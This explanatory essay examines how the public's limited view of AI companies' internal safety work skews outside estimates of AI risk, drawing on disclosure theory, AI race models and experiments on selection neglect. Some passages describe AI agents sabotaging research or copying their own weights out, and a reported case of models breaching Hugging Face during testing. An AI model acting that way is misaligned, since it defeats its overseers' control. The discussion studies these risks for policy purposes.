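# How unequal visibility of AI capabilities and safety work affects outside judgments of risk

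## What outsiders can see, and how that could mislead them

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. When one of them releases a model, it publishes scores on benchmarks, which are standardised tests of ability, and customers, researchers and journalists start trying the model. Much less becomes public about the company's safety work, which covers testing, security, monitoring, incident handling, and decisions to delay or withhold a model. Legislators, journalists, forecasters and ordinary citizens still have to judge how dangerous the technology is, and they do so as outside observers, without access to any company's private information.

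Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows relevant facts that the other does not. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat it as one of the main obstacles to managing AI risk in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment written with guidance from over 100 experts. They report that developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose and how the model performed on internal evaluations, but don't disclose much of this. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Bengio and colleagues conclude that policymakers sometimes lack evidence they need. They do not conclude that outsiders' estimates of risk are wrong, or that they err in a particular direction.

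AI releases and benchmark scores are public, but most safety work is not. The claim examined here is that this difference skews outsiders' estimates of AI risk. This is plausible, but it leaves open whether outsiders overestimate or underestimate the risk, and it treats "risk" as a single thing that people either see or fail to see.

### What is visible, and of what

An outsider who wants to judge the risk has to estimate how capable the models are, how good the safeguards are, and how often things go wrong.

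Capability is the easiest to see. A public release produces evidence that the company does not control. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists user reports, researchers' analyses, media coverage and scrutiny from competitors. The company usually also publishes a system card, which reports the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. There are also many benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues note that many fail to measure the skill they claim to measure, and that models sometimes underperform when tested, but anyone with an account can check roughly whether the product lives up to its scores.

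All of that evidence concerns released models. As Kwon and Casper point out, internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of a model it built (whether or not it ever releases the model), produces no such flow of evidence. Outsiders learn about it when the company decides to tell them. So the public's view of AI capability is based on released products, and it is out of date. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that the public typically hears of a new capability three to nine months after it exists, but he gave no data for this.

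Safeguards are harder for outsiders to assess. They can attack the public version of a model and see which attacks succeed, but they cannot see how the company watches for suspicious accounts, how well it guards the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief would need in order to run a copy), or what its own staff are allowed to do. For these they depend on the company's description, and the company decides what to include. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, is a fair example. In the passage that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI commits to publishing test results for major deployments and, for models above its "High" threshold, information about safeguards, but reserves the right to redact or summarise these where necessary, "such as to protect intellectual property or safety".

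The public version may also be the wrong thing to test. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which companies train to comply with any request and often use internally for research. Internal systems can have permissions that no customer gets, such as changing experimental code or starting a training run. Outsiders learn little about these internal systems by attacking the public chatbot.

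Outsiders know least about how often incidents happen, and none of them has a reliable count. An incident here is an event in which an AI system or its safeguards failed in a way that caused harm or could have. Bengio and colleagues say that the lack of incident reporting makes it difficult even to assess how well current practices reduce risk. The public has to rely on the news instead. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) draws on work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to explain that this is a poor substitute because press attention varies a good deal between themes and over time. News coverage can serve as an early warning, but it does not measure harm. Failures reach the press if someone outside notices them or someone inside talks, so a near miss that the company's own monitoring caught may never become public.

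Company documents fill some of these gaps, though unevenly. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that system cards can omit internal uses with no direct link to the released model, because the cards accompany releases. They prefer a report that comes out on a schedule. Some companies now write roughly this kind of report, periodically arguing how much risk their models pose, and often keep a fuller version private.

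### Danger before release

Outsiders' blind spot about internal models matters more if a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, argued that it can in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025. METR noted that most company safety policies at the time centred on testing a model before release. It argued that a powerful model can endanger third parties when a company merely has it or uses it in-house, unlike cars, toys and medicines, which mainly endanger the buyer. Thieves may steal the model, or employees may misuse it. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, may also pursue goals that nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside machines.

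Testing before release does little about theft, and nothing about misuse that happened while the company was already using the model. Withdrawing a product from the market doesn't remove the risk of theft either, because somebody can still steal the weights. METR wrote that a company that develops such a model in secret therefore puts the public at risk "without the public's knowledge or consent".

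This argument was hypothetical in January 2025, but it now has a real case behind it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during safety testing.

If METR is right, outsiders who feel reassured because no alarming product has come out are judging risk by the wrong event. That doesn't mean things are going badly inside companies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early study of how to govern internal deployment, calls it plausible that companies run internal systems with minimal scrutiny and incomplete guardrails. But it concedes that there is no public evidence "in either direction", so outsiders can't tell whether companies are being careful or careless.

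### How large the error could be

Suppose people make 100 dangerous attempts to misuse a model and the safeguards stop 90. An outsider who has heard little about the safeguards guesses that they stop 50. The outsider then expects 50 attempts to get through when only 10 do, and overestimates the danger fivefold. If the safeguards instead stop 50 and the outsider guesses 90, perhaps impressed by what the company says about itself, the outsider expects 10 attempts to get through when 50 do, and underestimates the danger fivefold.

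If safeguards stop a share s of N attempts, N × (1 − s) get through. An outsider who knows N but believes the share is g will misestimate the number that get through by a factor of (1 − g) / (1 − s). When safeguards are good, a small error in g can therefore produce a large error in the estimate. If they stop 99 attempts in 100 and the outsider guesses 95, the outsider will expect five times as many failures as actually occur. A company that improves from 95 to 99 removes four fifths of its failures, but the change would be hard to notice from outside.

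Outsiders also don't know how many attempts were made. Suppose an outsider who has read about few incidents thinks there were only 20 attempts and that the safeguards stopped half. The outsider would conclude that 10 got through, which is correct even though both estimates behind it are wrong. Outsiders must also estimate capability, which determines how much damage each successful attempt can do. Surveys tend to ask people how worried they are about AI, but the answers alone cannot show which of these estimates is wrong.

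### Rival predictions

Outsiders may worry too much about AI risk because they don't see good safety work. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI after about a year, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that safety was "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading the company's critics, that many people worked on it, and that most of the work went unpublished. Most of what he saw was on practical problems, such as abuse, self-harm and bioweapons, rather than theoretical ones, such as AI systems seeking power.

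A reader might fairly give this little weight on its own, because it is one person's view of one company, and a count of people at work does not show how well the safeguards hold. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* collects several other staff accounts, which are mixed. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk, though he allowed that colleagues might feel more pressure than he did. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, recalled pushback on publishing work that drew attention to such risks. If Adler's experience is common, some of what stays private is bad news, and the prediction is weaker.

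The opposite prediction is that outsiders are too calm because they cannot see incidents and stronger models. In the starkest version, Kokotajlo expects whichever company first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, to hide it for months while using it to build something stronger. A handful of people would then judge whether the system was safe, while everyone else based their opinions on older models.

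Publicity about safety could have the same calming effect without any hidden disaster. A critic writing in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* suspects AI companies of using their safety research to market themselves as safety-conscious and so avoid stricter rules. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, made the milder point in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025) that disclosure would make it harder for companies to "pretend their models are safer and more reliable than they are". But the same article reports that Anthropic and OpenAI warned their models were close to helping non-experts make biological weapons. Such warnings are unlikely to reassure people, so it would be a mistake to assume that everything companies say about safety makes people less cautious.

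More than one of these predictions can be true at once because they concern different estimates. For example, an outsider might underestimate both a company's safeguards and the capabilities of its unreleased models. Outsiders may also interpret a company's silence as bad news, which would give companies with good news a reason to publish it. Economists call this process unravelling.

### Why companies keep things private

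Companies' motives for withholding information affect which facts go missing. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies can legitimately limit what they share about training data to protect intellectual property, stay ahead of competitors and keep models secure. They add that nondisclosure can also hide problematic practices, such as training on copyrighted or unlicensed material.

The strongest reason to withhold details of safety work is to protect security and prevent misuse. A precise description of a filter or a monitoring system helps people who want to get past it. METR, which advocates openness, grants that transparency sometimes trades off against security, and compares the problem to software flaws, which a responsible finder does not announce immediately. Charnock and colleagues argue that describing how a company trains a model to behave well will generally not expose a specific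 weakness, but describing the safeguards that catch violations could. There is therefore a legitimate reason for outsiders to know least about some of the measures they most need to assess.

Competition gives companies reason to withhold more kinds of information. Charnock and colleagues note that figures on how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy and might push rivals to speed up. Safety knowledge can also become a trade secret. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues in which staff at self-driving car companies regarded crash data as a competitive edge and were reluctant to share it. AI companies may behave similarly, but the post says more mundane causes, such as the time it takes to write a paper, probably explain most of their unpublished safety research.

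Companies may also withhold information because they fear blame. Bengio and colleagues describe liability for AI harms as unsettled, partly because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice when full information about risk management is not public. A company that publishes a known weakness makes the tracing easier. It may also invite bad press and regulators' questions, which Charnock and colleagues list among the reasons for not disclosing. Kokotajlo adds the fear of being shut down, and recalls that the Manhattan Project hid from Congress partly for that reason.

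Companies that keep information secret for security hide safeguards that work along with those that don't, which could leave outsiders too worried. If they are protecting their reputation instead, they hide mainly failures, and outsiders would be too calm unless they allowed for this. Charnock and colleagues also raise the possibility that companies required to publish what they find may investigate less, in which case the companies themselves would lack the missing facts.

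### What counts as misjudging

Showing that outsiders misjudge the risk would require comparing their estimates with the true risk, which is unknown. Even full access would not reveal it. Bengio and colleagues stress that developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, or give robust, quantified assurances that it will avoid harmful behaviour.

The practical standard for judging an outside estimate of risk is an informed estimate, which is the judgment of a reviewer who has seen private evidence. Misjudgment is the gap between the two. Outsiders are too worried if their estimate is higher and too calm if it is lower. Both estimates must be answers to the same question about the same period. For example, a poll about the end of civilisation cannot be compared with a review of one company's monitoring last spring.

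Informed estimates are also imperfect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessments that use non-public information, warns that outside assessors often lack the access they need. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is one of the fullest reviews so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information, but METR let each company redact material about itself and withdraw silently before approving any of it for publication. METR also acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected some of its decisions, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It stands by its conclusions. But any errors in such reviews may well favour the companies, so an outsider who judges the risk to be higher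 than the reviewers do is not necessarily wrong.

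## What disclosure theory predicts when companies stay silent

Since about 1980, economists have studied what buyers should conclude when a seller knows a product's quality but says nothing about it. Their best-known result is called unravelling. Sellers with the best products disclose their quality, buyers then think less of those who stay silent, and the next-best sellers disclose in response, until almost nothing stays hidden. AI companies still keep a great deal of safety work private, so something must be stopping this process, and what outsiders should infer from the silence depends on the cause.

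### How silence unravels

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with boxes of apples. A buyer can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and may label the box vaguely or not at all, but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer should assume there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should assume that an unlabelled box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing from vagueness and may as well print the true number. Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist who sells to the buyer only once, the kind of seller with the most to gain from misleading people.

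The same argument applies to safety. Suppose there are 100 AI companies whose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with 100 the safest. Each company knows its own score, can prove it for free, and wants outsiders to think it as safe as possible. Outsiders know how the scores are spread but not which company has which. If they assume a silent company is average, they give it 50, and every company above 50 does better by publishing its score. The companies still silent then average 25, so outsiders who notice this lower their estimate for silent companies to 25, and those between 25 and 50 publish as well. The estimate then falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, until only a company at the very bottom has no reason to publish.

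Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, used a shorter argument to reach the same result for a salesman who may conceal facts but not misstate them. A company can always publish its true score, so it never has to accept a lower rating. Outsiders who reason correctly are right on average, so if they underrate no company, they can't overrate any either. Milgrom called the attitude behind this outcome "extreme skepticism", meaning that buyers assume a seller withholds information only if it is very unfavourable.

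### Why some companies stay silent anyway

Companies usually lose something by publishing information, which is one explanation for why some remain silent. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, trace this explanation to models by Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). A company may have to pay for verification, or competitors, customers and regulators may use the information in ways that hurt it.

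Suppose publishing is as bad for a company as losing 20 points of reputation. Let t be the score at which a company is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. If it publishes, it ends up with t − 20. If it stays silent, outsiders rate it at the average score of all companies between 0 and t, which is t/2. Setting t − 20 = t/2 gives t = 40. Companies above 40 publish, the others stay silent, and outsiders rate the silent ones at 20.

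That rating is correct as an average but wrong for nearly every company it covers. A company at 39 would be left with 19 if it published, so it stays silent and accepts a 20, about half of what it deserves. A company at 5 also gets 20, four times what it deserves. In this example the threshold is twice the number of points a company loses by publishing. If publishing took away 10 points, only companies below 20 would stay silent, and if it took away 50 or more, they all would.

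Bertomeu and colleagues show, however, that every company may still disclose at a moderate cost if very bad outcomes are common enough. Outsiders then group a silent company with the worst cases, and a company will bear a substantial cost to avoid that. This could matter for AI, where the worst cases are very bad, but only if outsiders have those cases in mind when they interpret a company's silence.

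A company may also stay silent because it has nothing to publish. In Dye's 1985 model, some firms have no evidence, and a firm that has evidence can pretend to be one of them. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) surveys later models and reports a common finding that unravelling fails when the audience is unsure how much evidence a sender has and the sender can't prove that it has none.

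To see how far this goes, drop the cost, and let only 75 of the 100 companies have evidence about their safety. Assume that the other 25 lack it through bad luck, so that their true scores still average 50. If companies with evidence publish above a score of t, the silent group contains those 25 companies plus 0.75t companies that are hiding something, whose average is t/2. The average of the whole silent group is

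(25 × 50 + 0.75t × t/2) / (25 + 0.75t).

A company scoring exactly t gets the same rating whether it discloses or stays silent, so this average must equal t. Multiplying out gives 0.375t² + 25t − 1,250 = 0, and the positive solution is t ≈ 33.3. Half of the companies therefore stay silent. Of these, 25 have no evidence to disclose and 25 are hiding scores that average about 17. Outsiders can't tell the two groups apart, so they rate all 50 companies at about 33, even one with a true score of 90 but no evidence.

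Silence looks worse as evidence becomes more common. The threshold would fall to about 24 if 90 companies had evidence and rise to about 41 if only 50 did. An AI company plausibly faces both obstacles, and Bertomeu and colleagues give an equation that combines them. With a cost of 20 and a quarter of companies lacking evidence, only companies that have evidence and score above about 56 publish. Two thirds of companies stay silent, and outsiders should rate them at 36, which is not especially damning.

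Bertomeu and colleagues treat both obstacles as a single disclosure cost that the company knows and outsiders can only guess at. For a company without evidence, the cost is infinite. When they fitted this model to a sample of managers' earnings forecasts, they found that costs were high on average and varied widely between firms. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which should not happen if every firm faces the same fixed cost. Earnings forecasts are very different from safety tests, but the finding is a reason not to treat publication as proof of good news, or silence as proof of bad news.

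### What it takes to be wrong on average

Outsiders in all of these examples lack information, so they misjudge individual companies, but their errors average out across the group. Secrecy makes the public too worried or too calm about AI only if people interpret silence too harshly or too favorably.

The size of the mistake depends partly on how companies react to it, because they decide whether to publish based on how the audience treats silence. The table shows this effect for the same 100 companies.

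| Situation | Rating outsiders give to silence | Companies that publish | True average of silent companies | Outsiders' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing is free, all have evidence | 50 | Above 50 | 25 | 25 too high |
| Publishing costs 20 | 50 | Above 70 | 35 | 15 too high |
| Publishing costs 20 | 20 | Above 40 | 20 | None |
| Publishing costs 20 | 0 | Above 20 | 10 | 10 too low |
| A quarter lack evidence | 50 | Above 50, with evidence | 35 | 15 too high |
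| A quarter lack evidence | 33 | Above 33, with evidence | 33 | None |
| A quarter lack evidence | 0 | All with evidence | 50 | 50 too low |

Outsiders who score silent companies too highly on safety underestimate the danger. They also get less information, because companies have little reason to publish when silence is judged generously. Outsiders who judge silence too harshly get more information. Their harshness does a lot of damage when some companies have no evidence to show, but none when every company has evidence and publishing has no downside, because then no company stays silent. Only experiments can establish whether people tend to judge silence too generously or too harshly.

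People who reason correctly can still misjudge a silent company if they are wrong about why it is silent. Suppose publishing costs 20, but outsiders have heard so much about security and trade secrets that they think it costs 40. They expect every company below 80 to stay silent, so they rate silent companies at 40. In fact, companies above 60 publish, and the silent ones average 30, so outsiders overrate them by 10. Outsiders who think the cost is only 10 underrate silent companies, rating them at 10 when the true average is 15. In an industry with thousands of firms, somebody would notice that the pattern of disclosure didn't match the assumed cost. A handful of leading AI companies provides hardly any pattern to check, and with so few, being right on average is little reassurance.

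### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

Grossman's result is about facts that a buyer can check at no cost, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasted these with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can easily verify because "best" has no precise meaning. A score on a named benchmark is like the diamond's weight. A company's claim that its monitoring would catch a model sabotaging its research is closer to the doctor's claim. Outsiders who can't check such a claim have no reason to penalise a company for not making it.

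Grossman's answer for products of this kind was the warranty. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can see whether it breaks down, so the seller can promise to cover the whole loss if it does. Buyers then treat anything less than a full warranty as a bad sign. Warranties might work for some ordinary harms from AI, but they would not work for a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage and many of the victims would not be its customers.

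The theory also assumes that a seller with evidence knows the quality of the product. AI developers often don't, since they can't always predict how a new model will behave. Dye's model allows for ignorance, but the worked example treated it as random, and an AI company can choose which tests to run. A company that expects an embarrassing result has the most reason to skip the test. If that is common, companies without evidence are worse than average, and outsiders should rate silent companies below the 33 in the example.

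Silence may also mean that a company's last good safety result is old. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) covers a case in which sellers differ only in how old their information is. If certifying it costs anything, sellers with fresh information disclose and those with sufficiently stale information stay silent. A safety test result goes stale in much the same way when the company keeps changing the model.

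To interpret a company's silence, outsiders need to know what it could have published. Milgrom acknowledged that his result assumed this "in an extreme form", with buyers able to check even a seller's claim to have reported everything. Members of the public rarely know which tests an AI company ran. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, and found that the seller reports the most favourable ones. If a company ran 20 tests and its system card shows five, a reader who knows about all 20 should assume that the other 15 results were no better than the worst of the five, but a reader who believes there were only five tests will not. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) makes this kind of selective reporting central to its account of AI markets, where suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks and under-report limitations and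 safety risks.

The assumption that fits AI companies worst is perhaps that a poor safety reputation hurts a silent company enough to make it publish. Buyers in Grossman's model pay for each apple. An AI company's customers care a great deal about what the model can do, but probably less about how well the company secures it or monitors its internal use. If a point of safety reputation is worth half as much to a company as the example assumed, a publishing cost of 20 has the same effect as a cost of 40 would in the example, and only companies above 80 publish.

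Companies also have more reason to publish capability results than safety results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of AI companies' openness, notes that capability results help companies sell their models, while reporting risks could increase their liability and the likelihood of lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues add that developers may be reluctant to publish stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards. A company with these incentives would publish most of its capability results and few of its safety results even if it did not intend to mislead anyone. A missing benchmark score is therefore much stronger evidence of a bad result than a missing account of the safeguards.

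The classic models cover a single disclosure decision, but AI companies make these decisions repeatedly. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) models a firm that can disclose information voluntarily between compulsory reports. A policy of candour would require the firm to announce potentially bad news more often, which could reduce its value more than disclosing sparingly would. An AI company that publishes one near miss may likewise worry that people will expect it to report the next one and will judge any later silence against that record.

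Departures from the theory's assumptions do not always make silence more likely. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) considers what happens when people process information imperfectly, as laypeople surely do when they read technical documents. In this setting, companies disclose fully when uncertainty about them is either very high or very low, but within a range between those extremes, more uncertainty means less disclosure. Complicated safety evidence therefore need not stay private just because few people can follow it.

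### When rivals are listening

Competitors read the same disclosures as the public, and what they learn can change how fast they work and how much safety work they skip. Disclosure may therefore change the risk itself as well as people's estimates of it.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines whether competitors behave more safely when they know each other's strength, using the case of two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. The version on the website of GovAI, a research organisation, is called *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and uses AI as its main example.

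Each side in the model has a research capability x, which chance sets somewhere between zero and a fixed maximum, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is k = x − s. The probability that side 1 wins is

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where m stands for the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. At m = 6 a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and when m is very large the slightest lead settles it. The winner then puts the technology to use. With probability s it works, and otherwise it causes a disaster that hits both sides equally. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster 0. Watching the rival win safely is worth 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between the two.

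The effect of openness is clearest in the extreme case where any lead is decisive and both sides know both capabilities. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its capability lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. If η = 0.9, a leader that is ahead by 0.9 or more chooses complete safety. With a lead of 0.45, the chance of disaster is 50%, and with a lead of 0.09, it is 90%. Revealing capabilities therefore makes a race safer when one side is far ahead, but much more dangerous when the two sides are close.

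Decisiveness determines which effect is larger overall. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' numerical example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above 6, and less dangerous when it is below 6. This qualifies a 2016 finding by Armstrong and colleagues that openness is more dangerous, because their model assumed that the stronger performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race in which neither side knows even its own capability is never riskier than one in which each side knows only its own. They consider such ignorance unrealistic, and it doesn't describe AI companies, which test their models constantly.

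Emery-Xu and colleagues chose two historical cases to show how their model works, so the cases should not count as a test of it. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961, when it learned that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Hidden information and a false boast had led a rival to overestimate a capability, with dangerous results. In the space race, the Americans were instead spurred on by public proof of what Soviet engineers could do, the launch of Sputnik.

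What a company reveals also matters. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a side reveals how strong its capabilities are but does not share them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers labs that publish their capability findings immediately, so that rivals can use them. No lab can then get ahead, and each bears all the hazard that its own research adds, so they slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing labs pass through the period of fastest progress in 18 months, while a common rule on research would extend it to 69 months. These models suggest that telling rivals they are close behind and giving them the means to catch up could have opposite effects, though both are forms of openness.

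Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a narrower kind of transparency, whether a firm can see that its rival has stopped. In their model, two firms advance a technology whose development might destroy the whole industry, and each decides when to stop for good. If each sees the other's decision immediately and knows the other is rational, they stop by a definite point. If detection is too slow, neither expects the other to reciprocate in time, and both may race until disaster is certain. But when firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can destroy an agreement to stop early by tempting each to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

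These models depend heavily on when a risk begins. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes the delay between internal and public capabilities, but assumes that internal capabilities create risk only after that delay. This is hard to reconcile with METR's argument that a model can be dangerous while it is still inside the company.

A lab that shows a rival evidence of danger may want the danger to look worse than it is, so that the rival slows down, whereas a seller of apples wants the product to look good. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), analyzes this problem with two competing labs, each with a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to disclose its warning evidence to the other.

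The labs can fall into what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, hysteresis being a lag between a change and the response to it. Each lab fears losing its place in the race, so it sets its threshold for acting on risk too high, and even a compelling warning then fails to bring about joint action. A lab that picks out evidence to make a warning look more severe can make this worse by undermining trust in whatever the labs share. It does the reverse of Milgrom's salesman, selecting the most alarming evidence rather than the most favorable. If it might have run ten tests and shared only the most alarming result, its rival can't tell how much to discount that result. The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence itself. Warnings are therefore likely to be less credible to the labs that most need them, which are those that could not have found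 the danger alone.

The model concerns labs, but the same reasoning applies to the public. People who suspect a company of exaggerating danger, for publicity or to hold back competitors, have reason to discount a genuine warning. This scepticism makes them less worried about AI, while scepticism about a company's silence makes them more worried, and a person can hold both.

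## Experiments on how people read missing information

Unravelling works only if the audience treats silence as bad news. Economists have tested this in the laboratory and found that many people don't do it enough. Psychologists who study trust have found an opposite tendency, in which people give failures more weight than successes. Most of these studies have nothing to do with AI, so applying them to AI companies takes some care.

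### What people conclude from silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a simple game. A sender with private information decided whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act on what the sender revealed or on the sender's silence. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders held back.

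Jin and colleagues also asked players what they believed about each other. Receivers mostly acted in line with their stated beliefs, so their mistakes came from the beliefs themselves. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and senders who expected a lenient reaction withheld more. If AI companies predict their audience's reactions equally well, they will withhold more from a public that judges silence leniently.

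Players lacked scepticism when they did not receive repeated feedback. People can apparently learn to distrust omissions if they keep finding out what was left out. Outsiders rarely get this feedback about AI companies, because much of what a company omits never becomes public, and the rest may emerge too late for anyone to connect it with a gap in a particular document.

Senders in the game always had information to reveal, but AI companies may not. The experiment therefore gives good reason to think that people are not suspicious enough of silence when they know somebody is hiding something, but it doesn't show how suspicious they should be of an AI company's silence.

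### Treating what one sees as a fair sample

The gap is obvious when a company publishes nothing, but companies more commonly publish some results and omit others, as mutual fund companies do in their advertisements. *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (Koehler and Mercer, 2009) found that the median performance rank of advertised funds was between the 79th and the 100th percentile, so the companies were clearly advertising their best-performing funds. In an experiment, both novice investors and financial professionals responded to advertised results as if nobody had selected them, unless the advertisement made the selection obvious.

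Selection neglect is the mistake of treating the information people happen to see as a fair sample of all there is. In a further experiment, Koehler and Mercer used a large, well-known company, and a simple cue about the wider set of funds corrected the error, though people's skill at statistical reasoning also mattered. They concluded that people generally understand how selection works but forget about the wider set.

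*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) measured the error more exactly. Participants at a University of Bonn laboratory estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn at random by a computer from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number that agreed with their guess. If fewer than three agreed, it added others to make three, and it kept the rest hidden. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting. An accurate final estimate could earn them up to €18.

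In one task the first number was 150, and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110 to anyone who had guessed high. These four numbers average 130. But the two hidden numbers must both be below 100, which makes each of them worth 70 on average, so the best estimate is

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110.

The 74 participants who faced this problem answered 119 on average. A comparison group of 38, who also saw a 70 on the screen for each hidden number, answered 110 on average.

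Enke scored each answer on a scale from 0, for the correct estimate, to 1, for simply averaging the visible numbers. Over eight tasks, the first group scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the comparison group, depending on the statistical method. However, few individuals made an error of about one half. Roughly half of the participants used a recognisable method consistently, and 87% of them either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely.

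Further versions of the experiment tested why people ignored the hidden numbers. When the computer hid numbers at random, so that there was no selection to correct for, many people still averaged only what they could see. Harder arithmetic made the neglect worse, even though the hidden numbers were no harder to work out. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut the median score from 0.50 to 0.10 and the mean from 0.50 to 0.30. When Enke asked participants directly, almost 80% could say what numbers above or below 100 would average. Most therefore had the skill they needed but hadn't thought about the hidden numbers.

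Feedback did not help in this experiment. Another group learned the true answers to six practice tasks first, but neglected the hidden numbers as much as the other participants. This seems at odds with Jin and colleagues' game, where people were not sceptical enough when they lacked repeated feedback. Perhaps it is easier to learn what it means when someone visibly says nothing than to notice that something is missing. Six practice tasks may also have been too few.

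Selection neglect can make people too calm or too worried, depending on who selects the information. Suppose an AI company runs ten safety tests, on which 100 is the safest possible score, and gets 30, 35, 40, 50, 60, 60, 70, 80, 85 and 90. The average is 60. The company publishes its best four scores, which average about 81, and a newspaper obtains the worst four, which average about 39. A reader who corrects only halfway for the selection would estimate the company's average at about 71 from the company's document, or about 49 from the newspaper. A reader who averaged all eight scores would get exactly 60, but only because the two selections cancel out.

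### Why a failure outweighs a success

Research on trust suggests that these eight scores would not count equally. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that events that destroy trust are more visible than events that build it, and that they have more influence on people who hear of both. His evidence concerned nuclear energy. He saw conflicts over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy, not a result of public ignorance or irrationality, and thought that technological and social changes that destroy trust had intensified them.

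Journalists can report an accident because it has a date, a place and often victims. When a safeguard prevents an accident, there is no such event to report, and often nobody knows that it would have happened. Enke notes that newspapers report terror attacks but do not run headlines about days without one. If an AI company's monitoring stops a dangerous request, the only trace may be a line in the company's logs. Publishing that line would show that the safeguard worked, but also that someone had made a dangerous request. A long period without accidents can also have several explanations, including good safety work, luck, and models too weak to do much harm.

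It may be reasonable to give failures more weight. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of an accident in any month and a careless company has a 5% chance. An outsider doesn't know which kind a given company is. One accident multiplies the odds that the company is careless by five. A month without an accident divides those odds by only about 1.04 (0.99 / 0.95), so it takes about 39 accident-free months to cancel out one accident.

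Secrecy makes quiet months even weaker evidence that a company is careful. If both kinds of company hide four accidents in five, the monthly chance that the public hears of one falls to 0.2% for the careful company and 1% for the careless one. An accident that becomes public still multiplies the odds that the company is careless by five, but it takes about 200 quiet months, or more than 16 years, to offset that. A careful company in a secretive industry can hardly earn trust through a clean record, because the public has little reason to believe that the record is complete.

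Later studies have looked at whether the effect depends on what people already think. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones. They noted that bad news might weigh more because it is more informative, or because British opinion already leaned against such food. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys about nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's initial trust mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad. An incident at an AI company may therefore damage trust most among people who already distrusted the company.

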